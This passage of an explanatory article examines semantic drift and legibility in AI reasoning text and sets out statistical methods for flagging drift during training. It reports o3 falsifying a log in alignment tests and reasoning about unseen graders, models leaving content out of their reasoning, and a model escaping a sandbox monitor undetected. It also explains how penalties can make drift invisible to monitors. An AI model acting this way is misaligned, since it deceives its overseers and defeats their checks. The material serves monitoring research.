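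The words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" stood out. Across five such tests, o3 rarely used them at early checkpoints. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the story, such as a person or program checking the answer.

The second change may be the growth of an existing sense rather than a new meaning, which would be graded change in the SemEval tasks. "Watchers" is closer to this, since it is ordinary English for people who watch, and a supervisor who read that o3 wanted "to appear plausible to watchers" would probably understand it. "Aggregator" is further from normal usage, and a reader could easily mistake it for part of the software in the task rather than an unseen grader.

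A change of topic could also explain part of the result. If o3 wrote more about supervision, "watchers" would refer to supervisors more often even if the word's meaning stayed the same. In a wider set of alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training. Remarks about being tested also became more common when o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would block it. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming increased in the log test while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

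To separate changes in topic from changes in meaning, researchers could collect passages about an outside grader from early and late in o3's training run and compare the names used for it. The name has changed if early checkpoints wrote "grader" where late ones write "aggregator", but only the topic has changed if early checkpoints never discussed grading.

The early figures are also uncertain when a word is rare. If an early checkpoint used "scoreboard" ten times and three of those uses referred to something outside the story, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 65%. A share of 60% at a late checkpoint could therefore be compatible with no change.

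Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these words only through extensive manual reading. The sentences around "aggregator" were not obviously broken, so looking for strange text could miss this kind of semantic drift.

When METR evaluated GPT-5, the model sometimes wrongly attributed the evaluation to other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya comment that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", at up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. Brand names sometimes broaden in the same way until they refer to a whole type of product. The published counts compare tests rather than training checkpoints, so they don't show that reward training broadened the word. The models may also have been wrong about who wrote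 the tests.

By the time OpenAI released o3, metagaming in the log test had fallen from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions such as falsifying the log had fallen from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had stopped writing such reasoning down. A drift score computed from the text would fall in either case.

### "Marinade", "disclaim" and "overshadow"

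Other words became common in o3's reasoning without any clear meaning. They include "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade", and sometimes appear in long repetitive strings. In an earlier study of deceptive behaviour, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. These words were also more frequent when o3 answered difficult science questions than in the alignment tests, so the topic of supervision can't explain why they are so common.

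Those counts measure only how often the words occur. The strings clearly make the text less legible, but it is harder to establish whether the words mean anything. Some uses are grammatical and make sense, as when a developer's instruction "overshadows" a user's, where a person would write "overrides". Others look like a fixed phrase being repeated. In one set of published transcripts, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" were in the exact phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Word vectors would help little here, because a word that occurs almost entirely in one phrase has hardly any contexts to compare.

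In an informal experiment, a user asked o3 for a new type of sudoku and scattered o3's own odd words, such as "marinade" and "disclaim", through the request. o3 went ahead with the puzzle without mentioning the words. When the user inserted random words such as "glitch" and "quantum" instead, o3 mentioned them and treated them as a request for a certain style. The user suggested that o3's odd words might be padding that slightly shifts the network's internal state but has no meaning.

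The contrast was weaker when someone else repeated the experiment. o3 alluded only briefly to the random words, and it did much the same with near-synonyms of its own odd words, such as "renounce" and "sauce". A sudoku with a glitch theme is also easier to imagine than one with a "disclaim" theme. Both experimenters could see only a summary of o3's reasoning, which might have left out a comment on the words.

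The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked o3 what a string of these words meant. It counted letters and tried synonyms, then began to repeat the string itself, with no sign that it noticed the connection. It eventually stopped repeating the string and tried shifting letters through the alphabet. This is some evidence that o3 has no definition to give. But the user's request and the model's reasoning are in separately marked parts of the text, and training may have changed how o3 uses the words only in its reasoning. A replacement test inside that reasoning would be much more informative, but only OpenAI could run it.

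The most degenerate text in o3's reasoning may come from its safety training rather than from reward training. Schoen drew this conclusion after OpenAI released a few samples from before the safety training, in which the long repeated strings were far rarer. "Redwood" and the new uses of "watchers" already appeared in those samples. If this is right, o3's structural and semantic drift came largely from different stages of training, and an average over all of its training would mix them up.

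### Legibility ratings and foreign scripts

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, rated the reasoning text of several models. Higher ratings mean less legible text:

| Model | How it learned to reason | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reward training from a base model | 4.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Readable examples as well as reward training | 4.30 |
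| QwQ | Reasoning examples and reward training | 3.78 |
| Smaller models distilled from R1 | Imitation of R1's text | about 3.3 |

The order is roughly what we would expect if reward training makes reasoning less legible and good examples help, although R1-Zero and R1 have similar ratings. The ratings don't show whether any word changed its meaning.

nostalgebraist doubts that R1's rating reflects the model at all. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's reasoning on difficult questions is long but fluent, and the illegible samples resemble what a badly configured server produces, a jumble of unrelated words that can also appear in final answers. Jose replied that, as far as he remembered, the services that returned clean text were the ones running compressed copies of R1, and that a lower temperature also reduced illegible text. So at least part of the rating depends on how the model was run.

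Jose found that removing illegible passages considerably lowers performance. Before publishing that result, Jose had predicted in a comment on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, a 2025 post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, that removing only the weird tokens would make performance worse, "though not much worse". The result and the prediction could both be true, because an illegible passage may contain useful working as well as strange words. Jose suspects that the strange words are leftovers that training happened to reinforce, and that removing them lowers performance partly because the model is not used to text without them.

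GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model for programming, mixes scripts in its reasoning. According to its system card, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence, and they were more common where the text had already begun to loop.

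This is structural drift, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese, and it mainly affects legibility. The comparison is between finished models, which may have learned from different text, so it doesn't show that reward training caused the increase. Counting scripts would also miss a switch into French or Spanish, because they use the same script as English.

### Where "Wait" came from

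Reasoning models often write something like "Wait, is that correct?" before they recheck a step. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that it usually came from the training data. The word had become several times more frequent during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and many people took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reconsider.

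One study examined 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Median accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Of 14 models that learned from examples of reasoning text, 13 began using the word. In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, the word was almost absent after the first stage of pretraining and rose to about 4 uses per 1,000 tokens in the next stage, when the training data included reasoning text.

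Once a model has the word, reward training can change how it uses it. These are the results for one released OLMo-3 run with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Before reward training | After | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per 1,000 tokens | 4.9 | 12.4 | Frequency |
| Share written as "Wait," with a comma | 88.9% | 37.5% | Form |
| Length of sentences that open with it | 11.8 words | 6.1 words | Form |
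| Appears after a planted error | 47.1% | 73.7% | Meaning |
| Appears after correct steps only | 19.9% | 25.4% | Meaning |

The last two rows come from a test that any developer with saved checkpoints could copy. The researchers prepared the opening steps of a solution, then made a second copy with one arithmetic error. Each checkpoint continued both versions, and the researchers recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. They summarise the results with a standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases:

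d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For "wait", d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so its presence distinguished errors from correct steps better than before. The word also appeared more often in both cases.

Suppose that one step in ten contains an error. Before reward training, about 21% of the uses of "wait" would follow a real error, compared with about 24% afterwards. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common, as words often do when they turn into grammatical markers, but they report that this prediction was wrong.

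They also grouped the uses of "wait" by their embeddings and compared the groups before and after the run. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.05, about 25 times the 0.002 measured between two halves of the starting model's text. The error test suggests that the word kept its function while its sentences became shorter and less formal. A developer who saw only the divergence score might conclude instead that the word had a new meaning.

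The effect of reward training varied with the method. After 400 steps from the same OLMo-3 base, the released recipe raised the frequency of "wait" to 1.58 times its starting level, while the researchers' own recipe lowered it to 0.81 times. In another experiment, they taught a small model to open sentences with "Wait" by showing it 512 examples. Reward training then removed the word, with no occurrences in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A control with a higher length limit ruled out shorter answers as the cause.

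Sampling settings had a large effect too. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the starting model.

Using a language model as the judge could also reverse the result. Human annotators labelled 60 sentences by whether each one revised an earlier step. By their labels, the rate of revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during the OLMo-3 run. One language model that judged the same sentences found a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, though a second model correctly found a rise. A legibility rating from a single model could mislead in the same way, particularly if the model judges text from early and late in training differently.

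The study covers one word, in English mathematics, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. It doesn't rule out that new words or meanings could emerge in larger runs. But it shows that a word becoming more frequent during reward training is poor evidence that the training introduced it.

### Is semantic drift the default?

Schoen argues that training on outcomes alone will usually produce considerable semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. Schoen co-wrote the metagaming post and so has seen much more of o3's reasoning than most people in the debate. Schoen also cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning. Its developers fine-tuned its successor on readable reasoning and rewarded it for staying in one language, though the language reward slightly lowered performance. Meta reported a related problem with gibberish in a programming model. Gibberish usually earned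 less reward and declined early in training, but it could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded.

On this view, models with clean reasoning were probably trained to produce it, perhaps unintentionally. Anthropic has acknowledged that graders saw the reasoning text during part of the training of several Claude models. Later models can also inherit the style by learning from earlier models' reasoning. Training pressure on the reasoning text can change its vocabulary. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a result from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon about a small experimental run with such pressure. Words related to cheating on the task became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%.

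nostalgebraist reads the same evidence differently and regards OpenAI's models, especially o3, as the exception. Reasoning text from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other families is much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reward training. nostalgebraist suspects that the starting data matter a great deal, so that a model which begins with clear reasoning tends to keep it. Nor does training on the reasoning text always make it clearer, since OpenAI's safety training seems to have made o3's worse. nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen's view is hard to test if every legible model counts as one that somebody must have trained to be legible.

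1a3orn adds evidence that some unusual text may come from human writing in the training data. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a penalty for long reasoning, shortens "Dog" to "Dg" when it solves puzzles about animals, although "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage of such shorthand took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89. Because the shorthand saves no tokens, it probably comes from human notes in the training data rather than being the start of a compressed code. The model's occasional Chinese words also suggest a human source, because they sometimes contain a character with the right sound and the wrong meaning, a typical mistake of people typing on a phonetic keyboard.

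The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Most of the evidence from nostalgebraist and 1a3orn is about legibility, whereas Schoen's main claim is about meaning. Schoen agrees that o3 hasn't invented a new language but argues that changed meanings are harmful enough on their own. Text can still look like normal English after semantic drift, so the fluent reasoning of models from many laboratories is good evidence against widespread structural drift but only weak evidence about meaning. Nobody seems to have checked what words such as "reward" refer to at successive checkpoints of those models.

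Schoen's positive evidence is also narrow. The checkpoint comparison covers four words in one training run, on tests that invite reasoning about supervision. GPT-5 uses some of the same strange words as o3, but 1a3orn suspects that GPT-5 learned from o3's reasoning. If so, the two models are not independent examples. The history of "wait" supports the view that a model's vocabulary depends heavily on its starting data. Reward training plausibly often shifts how models use some words, but the evidence doesn't establish that it changes their meanings greatly by default.

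Developers could settle much of this by training the same model for the same reward several times, with and without pressure on the reasoning text, and repeating this with starting data that contains clear reasoning and with data that contains strange reasoning. They would also have to disclose every grader or fine-tuning stage that used the reasoning text. If meanings shifted in nearly all the runs without pressure, whatever the starting data, Schoen would be right. If they shifted mainly in the runs that began with strange text, the starting data would be the better explanation. Researchers would need receiver tests or replacements on the words that seem to have shifted, because readability alone can't show whether their meanings changed.

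The strange words need a separate experiment. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, including a more efficient new language and *spandrels*, habits without a function that training reinforced because they happened to accompany good reasoning. Removing the words should hurt performance a great deal if they are a working language, but have little or no effect if they are spandrels. As a control, researchers should also remove the same number of ordinary words from the same passages, since any deletion makes the text less like what the model usually processes.

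### Why monitorability is a different measure

Two recent reports found that reasoning text is becoming less useful for supervision. They measure *monitorability* rather than language drift. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

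OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) uses two indirect measures: how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and *controllability*, its ability to change what its reasoning text contains when told to. Better pretraining and some changes to network design improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that reasoning text will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

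The first result is that base models with lower perplexity were better able to reason silently. Perplexity here scores each base model's predictions, not an agent's messages. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. A model can therefore become better at predicting ordinary language and harder to monitor at the same time.

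Controllability has changed quickly. It was still low when OpenAI studied it in March 2026, and reasoning text was generally easy to interpret. But in October, Cheng noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all the current models. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

The AI Security Institute published its own results in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked several properties in models before release and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

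- *Reasoning without writing.* GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
- *Leaving things out.* Recent models were better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions.
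- *Avoiding a monitor that sees only actions.* In the weakest simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for testing, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out escaped without raising an alarm. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The count excludes the runs in which the model refused, and the researchers had turned its safeguards off.

None of these measures tests whether a word has changed its meaning. A model that solves a 40-minute problem silently has no messages in which a word could drift, and a model that leaves out a topic on request may use its other words normally. The sandbox test doesn't involve reasoning text.

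Words can also change meaning without changing any of the three measures. If the guide and the fetcher swap "left" and "right", the guide still needs as many words as before, can still leave out a topic when told to, and produces the same actions for a monitor to check. But anyone who took the messages literally would look in the wrong drawer.

The two problems can still make each other worse. Korbak and colleagues' case for reading reasoning text depends on models needing to write down intermediate steps to solve difficult tasks. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, even a perfect test for drift would cover less of it.

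## Setting an alert threshold

Developers can't inspect every word whose use shifts slightly during training. An *alert threshold* is the score at which they flag a run for inspection, and a high percentile of a word's null distribution is a natural starting point. If "clear" scores below 0.020 in 99% of comparisons where nothing has changed, a score of 0.021 is statistically significant at the 1% level.

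A statistically significant change can still be too small to matter. With 20,000 uses per checkpoint, sampling noise in the earlier example would add only about 0.00002 to the distance between averages, so even a new meaning in 1% of uses (a distance of 0.00005) could be significant.

An alarm should therefore also require the change to reach a minimum size. Developers can decide what share of a word's uses would have to be altered to matter, alter that share deliberately, and use the typical resulting score as the minimum. The share might be 1% for "clear", because one misread message can leave a shelf empty, and much higher for "also".

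### Testing 500 words at 50 checkpoints

A developer who tracks 500 words at 50 checkpoints runs 25,000 tests. At the 1% level, about 250 of them, or five per checkpoint, will raise a false alarm even if no word's use changes. These alarms will also cluster if the developer compares every checkpoint with the same starting sample. If that sample happens to contain odd uses of "clear", for example, the word can set off a false alarm at many checkpoints.

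The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole run at 1%, a test should raise an alert only if its p-value is at or below 0.01/25,000, or 0.0000004. A permutation test's p-value is the share of random shuffles that score at least as high as the real data, so reaching a value that small takes at least 2.5 million shuffles. Running all 25,000 tests would require computing at least 62.5 billion scores.

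In a less demanding method, the developer shuffles whole messages, rescores each of the 500 words in standard deviations of its own null distribution, and records only the highest score. After a thousand shuffles, the developer flags any word whose real score exceeds 99% of the recorded values. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at one checkpoint near 1% and accounts for words that tend to move together.

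Developers who can tolerate a few false alarms can control the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

P₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m)·α

where α is the acceptable rate. It then flags every word up to that rank. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented checkpoint with 500 words and α = 0.05, where all the other words are above their limits:

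| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.00035 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.00038 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.00110 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

The Bonferroni correction flags one word and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The third word's p-value is above its own limit, but Benjamini–Hochberg flags it anyway because the fourth word's p-value is within its limit. If nothing has changed, Benjamini–Hochberg has a 5% chance of flagging at least one word at each checkpoint, so a run with 50 checkpoints would have two or three false alerts on average.

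Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, tested this procedure on posts from a forum for Liverpool football fans. "Shovel" occurred 5 times in the older posts and 35 times in the newer ones, and its average vectors in the two sets were 0.104 apart. Its p-value was 0.0212, which would be significant at the 5% level if it were the only word tested, but rose to 0.0605 after correction for the 97 words in the study. To save computing time, the researchers began with 1,000 shuffles per word and increased the number to 10,000 and then 100,000 only if the p-value was small.

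They also planted 500 changes in a vocabulary of about 31,000 words. Without the correction, on average only 71% of the ten highest-ranked words had really changed. With the correction, nearly all of the top ten had, and the share stayed at 96% or more through the top 177 words. But the corrected test flagged fewer than 190 words in each simulation, so it missed most of the planted changes. Many of the planted changes were tiny, and some affected only a single use of a word.

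The forum results show the same trade-off. People had judged 40 of the 97 words to be unchanged and the other 57 to have changed at least slightly. The uncorrected test flagged 8 of the first group and 32 of the second, while the corrected test flagged 5 and 25. The corrected test therefore raised three fewer false alarms but missed seven more of the words that people thought had changed.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure assumes independent tests, but words that occur together tend to shift together. They also go too far in attributing every non-significant difference to random variation. "Dank" and "roast" did not reach significance partly because each occurred only once in the older posts. A new code word in an agent's messages would have the same problem, so evaluators need more messages before they can call a rare word stable.

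### Finding when a word changed

*Change-point detection* looks at a word's whole series of scores and estimates when its average moved. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*, by Kulkarni and colleagues, applies it as follows:

1. Measure the word's distance from its position in the first time slice, for every later slice.
2. Convert each distance to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the average distance of all words in that slice.
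3. At each possible change point, subtract the average z-score before it from the average after it.
4. Shuffle the order of the z-scores 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled series gives a larger difference at the same point.
5. Keep only the points where the word's z-score is at least 1.75, and choose the one with the smallest p-value.

The z-scores measure each word's movement relative to the rest of the vocabulary. This removes false movement that affects all words, for instance because one slice is smaller, but it also removes real drift shared by all words. Suppose that "clear" has a distance of 0.15 when the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, which gives a z-score of 2. If every word's distance then increases by 0.25, the z-score of "clear" is still 2. Developers should therefore also track the unadjusted average distance.

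The method is better for analyzing a finished run than for raising an alarm during one. If a word jumps at the 50th checkpoint, its latest score is the highest of 50, but a random shuffle puts the highest score last one time in 50, so the p-value for a change at that point can't be below 0.02, however large the jump. In the historical data, the estimated change point for "tape" is 1970, although the word began to move in the 1950s, when magnetic recorders appeared.

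Kulkarni and colleagues track only words that occur in every slice, which would exclude any word an agent started using during training. Taking the smallest p-value from many points makes a false alarm more likely, so a developer should apply the same selection to every shuffled series.

### Adding up small rises

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, can raise an alarm during training by adding up small rises until they amount to clear evidence. Factories use it to notice when a machine has slipped slightly out of adjustment. For a word's drift score x_i at checkpoint i, the rule is

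y_i = (x_i − μ)/σ

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + y_i − k), with an alarm when C_i > h

- μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the null distribution.
- k is an allowance that the rule subtracts at every checkpoint, so that ordinary noise doesn't build up.
- h is the alert threshold for the sum.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that k should be half the rise the developer wants to detect. Among all charts with the same average time to a false alarm, the chart with this k detects that rise fastest. For a rise of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, and a common choice for h is 5.

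Here is an invented run for "clear", with μ = 0.020 and σ = 0.005:

| Checkpoint | Drift score | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.018 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 0.025 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 0.030 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

The sum passes 5 at the ninth checkpoint. No single score would have raised an alarm, even at the 1% level, which needs a y of about 2.3.

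*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares this rule with a chart that judges each score separately and raises an alarm at three standard deviations. These are the average numbers of checkpoints until an alarm, for charts that watch for both rises and falls:

| Real shift, in standard deviations | Separate scores | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
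| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly, so the chapter recommends running both charts together. It also describes a head start after a repair, in which the sum begins at h/2 instead of zero. This shortens the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 checkpoints to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. A developer who has gone back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the reward could use this head start to find out quickly whether the drift has returned.

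The standard settings are too sensitive for tracking 500 words, each with its own chart. A chart that detects only rises gives a false alarm about once every 930 checkpoints, so 500 charts would together give roughly one every two checkpoints. To get only about one false alarm across all the charts in a 50-checkpoint run, each chart must average 25,000 checkpoints between false alarms. By a standard approximation, that requires a threshold h of about 8.3, which raises the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10 checkpoints to about 17.

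### Why the standard tables fail for checkpoints

These averages assume that the noise in one score is independent of the noise in the next, but each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before. If training pushes "clear" towards slightly odd contexts, the effect will probably last for several checkpoints. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) describes the general cause as sampling faster than a disturbance fades. Saving checkpoints more often therefore makes the problem worse. Using the same starting sample for every score also correlates the scores.

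Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The variance of a long sum is then about three times that for independent scores, so the sum passes h by chance much more often than the rate given in the tables. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) calculated run lengths for this type of data and found that correlation can change them significantly.

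One remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and apply the chart to the prediction errors. These errors should be nearly independent, but they are harder to interpret than the scores. They can also hide slow drift, because the predictions soon adapt to it. If consecutive scores have a correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the scores shifts the errors by only about 0.58 of their standard deviation after the first shifted checkpoint.

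The other remedy is to keep the scores and set h by trial. A developer can apply the chart to control runs in which the words under test kept their meanings, and raise h until false alarms are rare enough. Repeated samples from a frozen checkpoint are not enough, because they lack the correlation that training produces. Supervised runs on the same tasks are a better control, though each requires a full training run.

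### Following a cheap score with a receiver test

A text-based score is easy to compute, but it can't distinguish a new meaning from a new topic. A receiver test can make that distinction but needs hundreds or thousands of messages per word. A two-stage alarm therefore sets a low threshold for the text score and runs the receiver test only on words that score above it.

For example, suppose that 5 of 500 words have changed, and that changed words score two standard deviations higher on average than unchanged ones. A strict threshold flags 1% of unchanged words and 37% of changed ones, while a lower one flags 5% and 64%. Suppose also that the receiver test flags 1% of unchanged words and 90% of changed ones, and that its errors are independent of the text score's. These are the expected results at one checkpoint:

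| Rule | Receiver tests needed | Changed words found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text score, strict threshold | 0 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Text score with a lower threshold, then receiver test | 28 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Receiver test for every word | 500 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The two-stage rule finds more changes than the strict text score and has far fewer false alarms. If each receiver test takes 300 messages, the rule needs about 8,400 messages, compared with 150,000 for testing every word. The second measurement needs fresh messages because the words were chosen for their high scores.

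The two-stage rule would still almost always miss a swap of "left" and "right" that leaves the text unchanged. Developers can catch some of these swaps by also testing some words that scored low. If they test 20 such words at random at each checkpoint, they will test each word about once every 24 checkpoints. They should test a word at every checkpoint if a mistake about it would be dangerous.

### Weighing missed drift against wasted inspection

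The 1% level is a convention and isn't based on the consequences of an error. SAS, a statistical software company, lists three ways to design a CUSUM chart: by the average time to an alarm, by the probability of errors, or by cost. Designing by cost is the most useful here because a false alarm and a missed drift have very different consequences.

If a missed change costs R times as much as an inspection, and an inspection would catch it, then inspecting is worthwhile when the probability of a real change is above 1/R. Suppose that 1% of words have changed and that the scores behave as in the previous example. Bayes' rule then gives the best threshold for each R:

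| Cost of a missed change, in inspections | Threshold, in standard deviations | Unchanged words flagged | Changed words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.60 | 0.5% | 27% |
| 20 | 1.83 | 3.4% | 57% |
| 200 | 0.65 | 26% | 91% |

The 1% level corresponds to a threshold of 2.33, which is right if missing a change is about as bad as doing eight inspections. That might be reasonable for a greeting, but the threshold is surely too high for a word that a supervisor relies on to notice a dangerous action. If missing a change is as bad as doing 200 inspections, the best rule flags a quarter of the unchanged words, which only makes sense if inspection is automatic and takes few resources.

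The calculation also suggests different thresholds for different responses. An automatic receiver test uses few resources, so a low score can trigger it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint wastes days of training, so a receiver test should confirm the drift first.

### Thresholds in published work

Kulkarni and colleagues use a z-score threshold of 1.75, which users can change, and they don't derive it from how harmful errors would be. The z-score compares words with each other, so if the scores were normally distributed, about 4% of words would exceed the threshold in any slice, whether or not anything had changed. Liu and colleagues use the conventional 5% level, but they tested its effects in simulations.

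Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, set a threshold for a language model that repeatedly revises its own answers. Their Goal Drift Index compares each answer with the model's original one:

GDI = 0.38·semantic + 0.29·distributional + 0.21·structural + 0.12·lexical

The semantic part of the index measures the distance between embeddings of whole answers, and the lexical part compares how often each token occurs. The structural part covers features such as length and layout, and the distributional part compares recent embeddings with the original ones. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44.

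The researchers chose this threshold to give the highest F1 score on examples that people had labelled as drifted or not:

F1 = 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of drifted answers flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Using the formula to set the threshold is better than choosing a round number, because it bases the threshold on human judgments. But the formula counts a miss and a false alarm equally, which is hard to justify for a safety measure. The best threshold also depends on how common drift was in the labelled examples.

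The calibration set was small, with 18 tasks according to one part of the paper and six according to another. Sahoo and colleagues describe the thresholds as specific to each type of task, yet all three are 0.44. They report that the average index stayed below 0.44 for programming, mathematics and truthfulness. But the overall average was 0.335 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so if the values were roughly normally distributed, nearly a fifth would exceed the threshold.

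The index is also a poor guide to changes of meaning. It can rise when a correct answer replaces a wrong one or when an explanation gets longer. If the words took on a new meaning but the text stayed the same, all four parts of the index would be zero. The researchers warn that anyone applying the method to a new field needs to recalibrate it.

### When the alarm becomes a penalty

A developer with a working drift score may be tempted to add it to the reward, so that training prevents the drift instead of merely reporting it. DeepSeek did this for the mixing of languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines a language-consistency reward as

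number of words in the target language / number of words

and adds it directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct solution with half its words in English earns 1.5 on an English task, while a wrong solution entirely in English earns 1. The model therefore has a reason to stay in English, but never enough to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. DeepSeek accepted the slight loss in performance because people found the text more readable.

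*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) shows that rewarding verifiably correct answers can change the language a model writes in. The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics translated into Ukrainian. Its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points to 71%, but the share of Ukrainian words in its solutions fell from 83% to 0.3%. Most of the switch to English happened between about steps 100 and 250, so a developer who saved a checkpoint every 500 steps would have missed it until most of the change had already happened.

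The model's attempts at mathematics problems were more likely to be correct when they were in English, so training made English more likely in later attempts. A language-consistency reward almost completely prevented the switch to English but also reduced the gain in accuracy.

The language reward doesn't always lower accuracy much. In a test of general knowledge in Korean, a Qwen model scored 31.0% when trained with the reward and 31.5% without it. The share of Korean words was 75% with the reward and 72% without. Adding harder problems to the training raised the score to 33.4% but reduced the Korean share to 23%.

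Counting words in the target language is a reasonable way to control language mixing, but it has no effect on semantic drift. "The key is on the right" gets the full score for English even if "right" now means "left". Penalizing movement in a word's embedding wouldn't reliably help either. The agent could keep the word in its old contexts and give the new meaning to another word, or change the word's meaning without changing its contexts. Training would keep the movement score low in either case, so a developer could no longer treat a low score as evidence of stable meaning.

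A penalty for moving away from the original model (a KL penalty) can have a similar effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the British AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in programming tasks after being told not to. The model trained with a KL penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the other model's reasoning did match. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that ordinary-looking text is more informative.

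Developers can also put pressure on reasoning text by accident. OpenAI found that some language models grading attempts during reinforcement learning could see the reasoning text. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI investigated and concluded that substantial harm to monitorability was unlikely, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees.

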